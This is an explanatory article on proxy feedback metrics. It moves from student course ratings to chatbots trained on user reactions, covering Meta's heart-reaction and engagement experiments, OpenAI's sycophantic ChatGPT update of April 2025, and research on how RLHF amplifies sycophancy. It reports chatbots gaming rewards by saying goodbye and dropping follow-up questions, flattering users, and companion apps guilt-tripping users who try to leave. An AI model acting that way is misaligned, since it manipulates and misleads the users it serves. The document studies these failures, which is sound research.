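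Their explanation is that good teachers demand more work, and that students rate a course by what they got out of it minus the effort it took. Suppose, for example, that a demanding teacher provides 10 units of benefit for six hours of work a week, and an easy one provides 7 units for three hours. For a strong student, each hour of work subtracts half a unit, so she rates the demanding course 7 and the easy one 5.5. For a struggling student, each hour subtracts one and a half units, so he rates the demanding course 1 and the easy one 2.5. If most of the class is struggling, the easy teacher gets the higher average rating, even though every student would have learned more from the demanding one.

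Two further findings support this account. Ratings were closer to the teacher's estimated effectiveness in classes with more students who had scored well on the entrance test. Ratings were also lower when students filled in the form on a cold or rainy day, even though the form asked about the whole course. This suggests students were partly reporting how they felt at that moment. Asking more students would not remove this weather effect, because the whole class usually fills in the form on the same day.

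Pellizzari has argued that ratings may measure, and thus encourage, the opposite of good teaching, according to KALW (2014). The Bocconi study supports the claim about what ratings measure. It provides less evidence about what they encourage, because it follows one group of students under one set of rules and can't show whether teachers became less demanding to protect their ratings.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

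For decades, defenders of ratings could cite a large body of research. Researchers typically took a course with many classes and a common exam, and checked whether the classes that rated their teachers highly also did well on the exam. Peter Cohen's *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981) combined data from 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between exam results and the overall rating of the teacher. Cohen considered this strong support for ratings as a measure of effective teaching.

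Uttl and colleagues object that Cohen gave a study of five classes as much weight as a study of fifty. With five classes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.2 for a hundred classes. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies that get published will tend to be those with extreme correlations. The small studies did report some implausibly high correlations, including several above 0.9, while the large ones mostly found little correlation.

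They therefore reanalysed Cohen's data and carried out a new meta-analysis of 97 studies, about 40 percent of which covered ten classes or fewer. One of their methods corrects for the small studies by using the trend across study sizes to estimate what an extremely large study would find. They also looked separately at studies that adjusted for students' ability or knowledge before the course. These adjustments matter because few of the universities assigned students at random. The table gives their results for overall ratings of the teacher.

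| Studies included | Average correlation with exam results | After correcting for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's studies, reanalysed | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| All 97 studies | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that adjusted for prior knowledge or ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

Uttl and colleagues regard the last row as the best evidence and conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated teachers. The figure of −0.06 has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.07, so a strong positive link is unlikely. But such corrections depend heavily on the largest studies. Three of these, on economics courses described in a single article, contain about a fifth of the classes in the meta-analysis. The true link may well differ between subjects and universities.

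The exams in these studies tested what students knew at the end of the same course. At the Air Force Academy, students of higher-rated teachers tended to do better in that course but worse in later ones. So even if Cohen's figure were right, it would not show that highly rated teachers prepare students well for later courses.

### The case for asking students

According to Uttl and colleagues, defenders of ratings say that they are cheap and convenient, show the public that universities take teaching seriously, and give students a say. Students are also the only people who watch a teacher all term. A colleague who visits one lecture will not find out whether the teacher answers emails or returns essays in time for students to use the comments.

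Highly rated teachers may also help students in ways that exams don't measure. Carrell and West cite research by Florian Hoffmann and Philip Oreopoulos, who found that how students perceive a teacher affects whether they drop the course and whether they take more courses in the subject. A teacher who persuades students to continue with mathematics has done something valuable, even if their marks are ordinary. The Air Force Academy and Bocconi studies could measure little of this benefit, because the later courses they used were compulsory.

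### Lenient grading

A teacher can also raise her ratings by giving higher grades. Students rate her before they get their final grades, but by then they have usually seen some marks and know roughly what to expect. Braga and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Anthony Krautmann and William Sander, which found that teachers who give higher grades get better ratings even when their students have learned the same amount. Several other studies have had similar results, and many researchers think this is a major cause of grade inflation.

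Holding learning constant matters because students who learn more should get better grades and may also be grateful to the teacher. But the comparison depends on how well learning is measured. At Bocconi, teachers generally marked their own students' exams, so the link between high grades and good ratings could reflect generous marking, good exam preparation or both. A senior teacher limited generous marking by checking for large discrepancies between classes. Teachers at the Air Force Academy shared the marking, which rules out leniency as an explanation there, so preventing grade inflation would not be enough to make ratings track later learning.

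However, Cohen's review found a stronger link between ratings and exam results when someone other than the teacher marked the exams. This is some evidence against lenient marking as the whole explanation, since outside marking should have weakened a link that came only from leniency.

Lenient grading resembles rating inflation on freelance platforms, except that both sides can give each other high marks. The student gets a better grade and the teacher a better rating, while employers and the teachers of later courses find grades less informative. Neither the student nor the teacher has to propose a deal, and the student may sincerely think a course is good when she is doing well in it.

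### The Ryerson ruling

Ryerson University in Toronto (now Toronto Metropolitan University) began arguing with its faculty union about student ratings in 2003, and the union filed a formal grievance in 2009 (Farr, 2018, *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty*). In June 2018 the arbitrator William Kaplan ruled that the university could no longer use ratings to measure teaching effectiveness when deciding on promotion or tenure.

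Goldblatt Partners' *Should student evaluations be used in tenure and promotion?* (2018), a law firm's summary, describes the expert evidence the arbitrator accepted. It included findings that ratings are affected by a teacher's race, gender, accent and age, by class size and by the amount of mathematics in the course, but most strongly by the grade students expect and how attractive they find the teacher. Nobody contested this evidence, so the arbitrator did not test it against the best case for ratings.

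Kaplan also objected to averages. A teacher who gets the top mark from half her class and the bottom mark from the other half has the same average as a colleague whom every student rates in the middle. He ordered the university to show how many students gave each answer, along with the response rate, and to replace the numbers on the form with letters. It also had to delete the question on whether the teacher was effective overall, and to train the people who evaluate teachers about bias in ratings.

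The ruling still lets promotion committees use ratings as information about students' experience. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018) lists several parts of that experience, including whether teachers are available, treat students respectfully and give timely feedback, which students can judge well. But the university's list also includes whether the assignments and course materials improved students' understanding, which is hard to separate from the teacher's effectiveness. A committee that reads these answers may use them to judge effectiveness, which the ruling forbids, without putting that judgment in writing.

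Committees must judge teaching effectiveness itself from colleagues' assessments and a detailed file about each candidate's teaching. But the university warned that colleagues can also be biased, and candidates choose much of what goes into their own files.

### Waiting for later results

Carrell and West's data suggest that universities could instead judge teachers by how their students do in later courses, but this would be slow and imprecise. Classes differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the teacher, such as a few disruptive students. By the study's estimates, even after a teacher has taught seven classes, less than half of the variation between teachers in their students' later results reflects teaching. Most universities also let students choose their teachers and courses, so they could not make as clean a comparison.

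A simpler option is to ask students again after they have taken the next course. Researchers have tried something similar with AI systems, collecting feedback once the outcome is known. By then, students can tell whether they understood the calculus or had only practised for the exam. But some will have forgotten the details, and others will blame their old teacher for the new one's failings. The university would also have to find students who gave up the subject, since their calculus teacher may be the reason they left.

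## Meta's chatbots and the attempt to train on heart reactions

None of the university studies could show whether teachers changed their teaching to get better ratings. A company that runs a chatbot can test the equivalent question by training copies of one model on users' ratings to different degrees and giving each copy to randomly chosen users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

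Standard RLHF relies on paid annotators who follow written guidelines and may want different things from a chatbot than the public does. Han and colleagues therefore turned to ordinary users' reactions. They called these reactions practical proxies and didn't claim that they measure satisfaction exactly.

### Choosing the heart

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to react with an emoji. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to read as good or bad, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last point, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for differences such as how many prompts the users sent that day.

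Users whose share of responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. The team chose hearts because they had the strongest link to retention. But someone who likes chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, so the link doesn't show that better responses made people stay.

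Users also give hearts to only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages. Ratings are rare for other AI assistants too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that software developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns with a coding assistant, or 0.6 percent. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports only 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 conversations with a Chinese assistant. In the same conversations, users repeated or rephrased a request about 15,000 times, which often suggests that the first answer was poor. By comparison, patients at the telemedicine company Included Health rated about seven in ten visits.

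### A model that predicts hearts

The team trained a reward model on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's latest response, and whether the user had given that response a heart. A random million would have included only about a thousand hearts, so the team added more until they made up a tenth of the examples. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, including good ones that the user hadn't bothered to react to.

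The reward model scored a response that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85 percent of the time. It did even better at comparing whole chatbots. The team had it score responses to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions, none of them trained to get hearts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in how often real users gave hearts. Meta could therefore predict fairly well whether users would give a new version more hearts before releasing it.

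But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. When the researchers read responses that had received hearts, they found encouraging messages, messages that closed a conversation, and factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also tended to give low scores to refusals, including justified ones, because people rarely send hearts in response to a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly.

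Hearts also differ from the usual RLHF data because an annotator compares two responses to the same request, while a heart shows only that one user liked one response, perhaps because of something earlier in the conversation. To test how much the missing comparison matters, the team took a public set of annotators' comparisons and removed one response from each pair. A reward model trained on the rest was only about 3 percent less accurate. Losing the pairs therefore seems to matter little, but the test doesn't show that a user's heart is as informative as an annotator's choice, since the labels still came from annotators who had seen both responses.

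### Three versions of the chatbot

The team then trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Meta's language model. In all three, the reward combined a helpfulness model with a weight of 0.7 and a safety model with a weight of 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, so hearts never made up more than about a quarter of the total weight. At each step, the model wrote four responses to a prompt, and training made it more likely to produce the one with the highest score. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty limited how far the model could move from its starting point.

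Without such limits, repeated selection can quickly make a rare habit common. Suppose 0.72 percent of a model's responses contain some phrase that always gets the top score. If the model writes four responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the phrase appears in about 2.8 percent of the kept responses. If the model learns to match that rate and the process repeats, the share rises to 11 percent, then 37, then 84.

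Meta gave each version to randomly chosen users and collected at least a million prompts per version. The table shows the results, along with scores from separate tests of helpfulness and safety.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
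| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase raised the share of responses that received a heart from 0.1 percent to 0.128 percent, or about one additional heart for every 3,600 responses. The 95 percent confidence interval is 187 to 374 additional hearts per million responses. For the version with the smaller weight, it is 7 to 187. These intervals assume that responses are independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

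Even the larger increase is tiny compared with the differences between users that had led the team to choose hearts. If hearts themselves made people stay, and the effect were as strong as in that earlier comparison, an increase from 0.1 to 0.128 percent would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02 percent. The gain matters only if the extra hearts indicate that the many users who never press anything were also happier. Han and colleagues don't report whether retention changed in the test.

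The paper reports the loss of helpfulness as 4 percent for the smaller weight and 16 percent for the larger. These percentages are hard to interpret, because only differences between reward-model scores are meaningful. With the larger weight, the gap is 0.25 points, which by the Bradley–Terry formula means that annotators would prefer the version without heart training about 56 percent of the time. With the smaller weight, they would prefer it about 52 percent of the time. The loss is moderate, but the paper's introduction overstates the result when it describes helpfulness and safety as maintained.

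The chatbot's tone changed most visibly, becoming more cheerful with more exclamation marks, while the length of its responses hardly changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Warmth is a large part of what users want from those conversations, so some of the additional hearts probably reflect better service. A cheerful tone is much less useful to someone asking about a drug interaction, especially if the training made the chatbot less helpful.

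### Why the model learned to say goodbye

Users often give a heart as they leave. For example, when the chatbot wishes a user a lovely evening after giving her the recipe she wanted, she might put a heart on that message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Training a model to say goodbye more often is a case of causal Goodhart, because goodbyes are a sign of a good conversation but don't cause one.

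Training on hearts made the model say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version trained with the most weight on hearts said goodbye again and again to a user who typed gibberish.

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their responses. A user who is busy typing an answer to a question has less reason to add a heart. Losing these questions could do more harm than a stray "bye". For example, if a customer's broadband keeps dropping, an agent may need to ask whether it happens on every device before it can give useful advice.

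The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. The version with the largest weight produced about 20,800 more responses containing "bye" per million than the version without heart training. If these received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for about 20 of the 280 additional hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, where gaming is much harder to distinguish from improvement. Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the version with the largest weight, because only that version repeated its goodbyes. But the share of responses containing "bye" also almost tripled in the other version trained on hearts.

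The paper suggests rewarding a high heart score only when the response also scores well for helpfulness. In the experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the reward for a high heart score didn't depend on whether the response was helpful. Under the suggested rule, a goodbye would still earn a reward when the user was leaving, but probably not in reply to "hello". The rule would do less to prevent false answers unless the helpfulness model was better at detecting them.

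### Four problems with reactions

A second group at Meta tried several kinds of user feedback and decided against using them as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. They found four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

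*Delayed feedback* means that people tend to rate the final answer without rating the clarifying questions that led to it. A reward model trained on these ratings scores long answers higher than questions, which is consistent with the loss of follow-up questions in the heart experiment.

*Ending bias* is users' tendency to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues say this reproduces the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

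*Uneven ratios* arise because users rate some activities more favourably than others. Suppose 95 percent of ratings in romantic role-play are positive, compared with 60 percent for requests to draw a picture. A reward model can then predict ratings quite well by detecting romance, without learning what makes a romantic response or a picture good. It might also reward a chatbot for steering other conversations toward romance.

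*Confounding context* means that the reward model's score depends too much on whether the user already seemed happy. If she has just called the last answer perfect, almost any polite reply will get a high score.

Users also praise behavior that a developer may not want more of. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined users' replies to chatbots in two large collections of conversations and found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise a model for answering an improper request instead of refusing it. In one collection, many users were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised the model to encourage it. The difference in toxicity is weak evidence by itself, because the language model that identified the praise often misclassified messages,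 but it is consistent with Meta's finding about hearts and refusals.

### Engagement is also a proxy

Meta's aim in the character project was engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in a test on which users engaged with the characters. Depth is how much users did when they engaged, such as how many messages they sent. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen users for a week each. The best increased breadth by 8.8 percent, and another increased depth by 19.4 percent.

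Engagement is itself a proxy for how much the chatbot benefits its users. Someone who sends a character 200 messages in an evening may be having a wonderful time or putting off calling a friend. Nie and colleagues don't report any measure of whether people were better off for chatting more. They did test other abilities, and found that some declined as the chatbot got better at conversation. The version Meta launched solved 50.5 percent of problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.0 percent for the model it was based on, though this matters little for a fictional character.

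Other companies had used engagement as a reward earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model for the companion app Chai, trained on signals such as whether the user kept talking. The app then sent the highest-scoring of several possible replies. Conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and retention rose by more than 30 percent. Irvine and colleagues considered this a success because they saw engagement and entertainment as the critical things to optimise in a social chatbot.

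A reward for longer conversations encourages a chatbot to keep people from leaving, whereas Meta's heart-trained model said goodbye too soon. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that controversial and unfriendly messages tended to become more common with training on conversation length and less common with training on users' sentiment or reactions.

Many companion apps try to keep people from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user and say goodbye 1,200 times across popular companion apps. In 37 percent of cases, the companion replied with a guilt trip, a teasing hint about something the user would miss, or a similar tactic. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The participants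 stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app. A week-long test of depth would still count every angry reply as a gain. The study doesn't show whether developers wrote these tactics into the apps or whether they emerged from training.

There are practical reasons to optimize for engagement, even in mental health care. *SAGE* (2026) describes how the makers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, adjust its instructions to increase the share of users who return the next day. They chose this measure over symptom questionnaires because the app records it automatically, while questionnaires burden users and many stop answering them. They also note that heavier users of Ash improved more on a standard depression questionnaire, and that nobody can benefit from an app they have stopped using. Before testing new versions on users, they exclude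 any that do worse on checks for safety or sycophancy.

These are good reasons to track whether people return, but weaker reasons to select versions of Ash on that basis. People may use Ash more because they are improving, but a version that makes users dependent would also bring them back the next day. *Position* (2026), a paper advocating language models that serve users' well-being, argues more broadly that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into training rewards. Occasionally giving a questionnaire to a random sample of Ash users could at least show whether higher retention still went with fewer symptoms.

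### Version 12

The character project's main reward model learned from annotators' choices of the more engaging of two responses. Before releasing a new version, the team calculated its win rate, or how often the reward model scored the new version's response above the previous version's response to the same prompt. They calculated it separately for prompts from real users and from internal testers.

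Version 12, released in November 2024, had a 70.7 percent win rate on user prompts, the highest of any version. But when Meta tested it on users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent. The table shows the versions before and after it.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
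| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation, saying that training pushed the model toward responses the reward model couldn't judge reliably. This is an example of extremal Goodhart in a live product. The fall in depth was only just statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about −5.6 to −0.2 percent. Still, a model with such a high win rate should have done much better than the one it replaced.

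The team then set a ceiling of 65 percent on win rates, with 60 percent as the ideal. This remedy is unusual because it treats a very good score as a warning, much as Porsche was suspicious when its net promoter score reached 69.8.

The evidence for the 65 percent limit is thin. Version 11 had exceeded it and greatly increased engagement. The paper says that later versions kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1 percent and did very well. The gap between the win rates on user prompts and internal prompts fits the results better. Version 12 was preferred on user prompts but clearly worse on internal ones, a gap of 27 points, while the gap was 11 points for version 14 and 3 for version 11. The team also began watching for such gaps, which seems the more useful precaution, though one failure is not enough to establish either rule.

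Reward models also go out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5 percent of the September choices but only 57.2 percent of the October choices, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. After the team added the October data, accuracy on those choices rose to 72.1 percent. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest version of the chatbot also produced 10.6 percent more depth than training on prompts from older versions.

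Some unwanted habits don't come from the reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so a developer who blamed users' taste for emojis would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

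### What Meta kept

Neither group gave up on users' reactions. Han and colleagues preferred the version that gave hearts a weight of 0.1, which they thought struck a healthy balance. They also recommended using predicted hearts to check new versions before release, as long as separate checks cover helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

Nie and colleagues kept their predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue, but dropped the one for heart reactions. They use the two remaining predictions as additional scores when choosing which of several responses to include in the next version's training examples. Annotators' preferences remain the main reward. Nie and colleagues don't report how much version 12 had relied on user signals, so its failure is better evidence against optimizing too hard against any reward model than against using thumbs ratings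 in particular.

Ranking examples this way limits the damage, because the scores only help to choose among responses that existing models write, rather than steering the model through thousands of training steps. But the biases remain in the ranking. If two responses are equally engaging and only one ends with a warm goodbye, that one will still tend to get a higher thumbs-up score.

Lowering the weight on hearts has similar limits. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 avoided about 70 percent of the loss in helpfulness but also gave up about two-thirds of the additional hearts, and it avoided less than 40 percent of the additional goodbyes.

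## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered its users

Meta tried the chatbots it had trained on heart reactions with a sample of users, so it could see the damage before deciding what to release. In April 2025 OpenAI gave all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users a new version trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It praised them so lavishly that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

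OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. That November, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added employees' recollections in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. Some spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

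### From the first tests to the rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released five major updates to it since May 2024, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff typically test many small training changes separately and then combine them.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave these to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

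OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. One member said it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good test results. It launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

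The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses. One of them jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI also described more worrying behaviour, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

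OpenAI's accounts contain no figures that explain why users in the A/B test liked HH, the version that drew so many complaints. The complaints came from the most vocal users, so most people may have kept liking it. Flattery may also look better to the person receiving it than to strangers who see a screenshot.

### Two explanations of the cause

ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and was "likely amplifying the shift", and it described this as an early assessment.

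Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler and more confident diagnosis. They write that teams at OpenAI examined how they had made HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

The accounts also differ about the warning before launch. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the channel was separate from the formal review, but then some staff were worried about sycophancy specifically, beyond a feeling that something was "slightly off".

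To find out how much the clicks contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same version without them and compare the two. It has not described doing this, and there is some reason to doubt that the clicks were the only cause. The version it restored, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If the new reward signal arrived only in April, something else must have made GG flattering. But OpenAI describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as its usual practice in its first account, so GG's training may have used them in some other way.

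### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. They consider requests in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the model's possible responses into those that agree with it and those that don't. For simplicity, call the second group corrections. The effect of RLHF depends on which group has the high scores. If training reaches its optimum,

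new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁ / m₀

where m₁ is the average of e^(score/β) over the agreeing responses that the starting model would write, m₀ is the same average over its corrections, and β is the price of moving away from the starting model, as in the earlier description of RLHF. Training increases sycophancy exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

In the simplest case, the reward model gives one score to every response that agrees with a user's false belief and another to every response that corrects it. If raters prefer the agreeing response in 55 percent of comparisons, its score is 0.2 points higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. The table shows how often the trained model agrees with a false belief if the starting model did so 20 percent of the time.

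| How often raters prefer agreement | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 8% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 52% | 21% | 27% | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% | 93% |

A developer reading the comparisons might not notice that raters chose agreement 55 times in 100, but with β at 0.1, training on this preference more than triples the rate of sycophancy. If raters instead choose correction 55 times in 100, the same training nearly eliminates sycophancy.

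The starting model's confidence limits how much flattery the training adds. The same training that raises agreement with one false belief from 20 to 65 percent raises agreement with another from only 1 to 7 percent. Flattery should therefore grow most where the model was already uncertain, as it might be about a business plan.

When training is light, a developer can predict whether agreement will rise or fall by comparing the average scores of agreeing responses and corrections. Under heavier training, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth is flattery that scores 3. Under light training, with β at 2, agreement falls from 20 to 17 percent because agreeing responses average only 0.3. Under heavier training, with β at 0.5, it rises to 58 percent. A developer who checked only after light training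 would conclude that the reward discouraged agreement.

Rare responses can also have the opposite effect. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 percent of comparisons, but the average agreeing response scores slightly lower than the average correction. Counting how often raters prefer agreement is therefore not enough to predict the effect of light training.

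Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual quiz questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. With best-of-n selection, increasing n made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

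So these reward models favoured correction on most questions, which is better than the usual account of RLHF suggests. But quiz questions have clear answers that a rater can look up. The results are weaker evidence about questions such as whether someone should quit her job, where a rater has little to judge by except how the response feels.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request rates the response, because raters favour answers that match their own beliefs. A user with a misconception rates the answer with that misconception in mind, whereas a paid annotator may not share it. Shapira and colleagues don't test this conjecture, but if it is right, ChatGPT users' clicks were a riskier source of reward than ordinary annotators' judgements.

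### A penalty for agreeing

The proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example with a 55 percent preference, subtracting 0.2 points cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 20 percent for any value of β. In general, the amount is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to the result of RLHF that keeps the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was at the start. The penalty doesn't change the ranking among responses that agree with the false belief, or among those that don't, so training can still favour clear explanations over muddled ones.

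The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that the starting model had. It also requires detecting that the user's belief is false and that the response endorses it. Responses can endorse a belief subtly, by choosing which facts to mention, and training against an imperfect detector rewards the kinds of agreement it misses. The paper derives the penalty without testing it, though it cites earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection.

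### How much people prefer agreement

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three public collections of human judgements to examine whether people prefer responses that agree with the user. In HH-RLHF (unrelated to OpenAI's HH), crowdworkers chose responses as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains votes from real users, and Community Alignment contains judgements from people in five countries, collected to study differences in values. A language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. In a check on 299 examples, it matched the majority of three human graders 92 percent of the time.

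| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when the user made a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

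Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery. The gaps are small and often largest where agreement is appropriate. People should prefer a response that agrees with them when they are right.

However, the theory makes small gaps less reassuring. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response was preferred 59 percent of the time in the first two collections and 52 percent in the third, and training can greatly amplify preferences of that size. Much of this agreement was deserved, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table. But a reward model trained on many examples of users being praised for being right may learn to score agreement highly whether or not the user is right.

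The 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own requests. But HH-RLHF's raters were also asked to judge as if they were the user, and the gap there for invalid moral claims was only 3 points. The datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether the conjecture is right, and none of them includes clicks from ChatGPT's users.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 admirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. The researchers trained a small model on each set of instructions, and another on instructions that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained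 toward the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, against 36.9 percent for their opposites. After ten steps, the gap had been 0.3 points. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects. The experiment therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often.

OpenAI had said that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The study's results make a broad effect more plausible. The researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. However, the profiles were synthetic,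 and a real chatbot's memory may be patchier.

### Choosing versions by A/B test

OpenAI's way of choosing between finished versions could have made ChatGPT more flattering even if the company had never trained on clicks. An A/B test favours whichever version scores better on the measures the company watches, which at OpenAI include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product.

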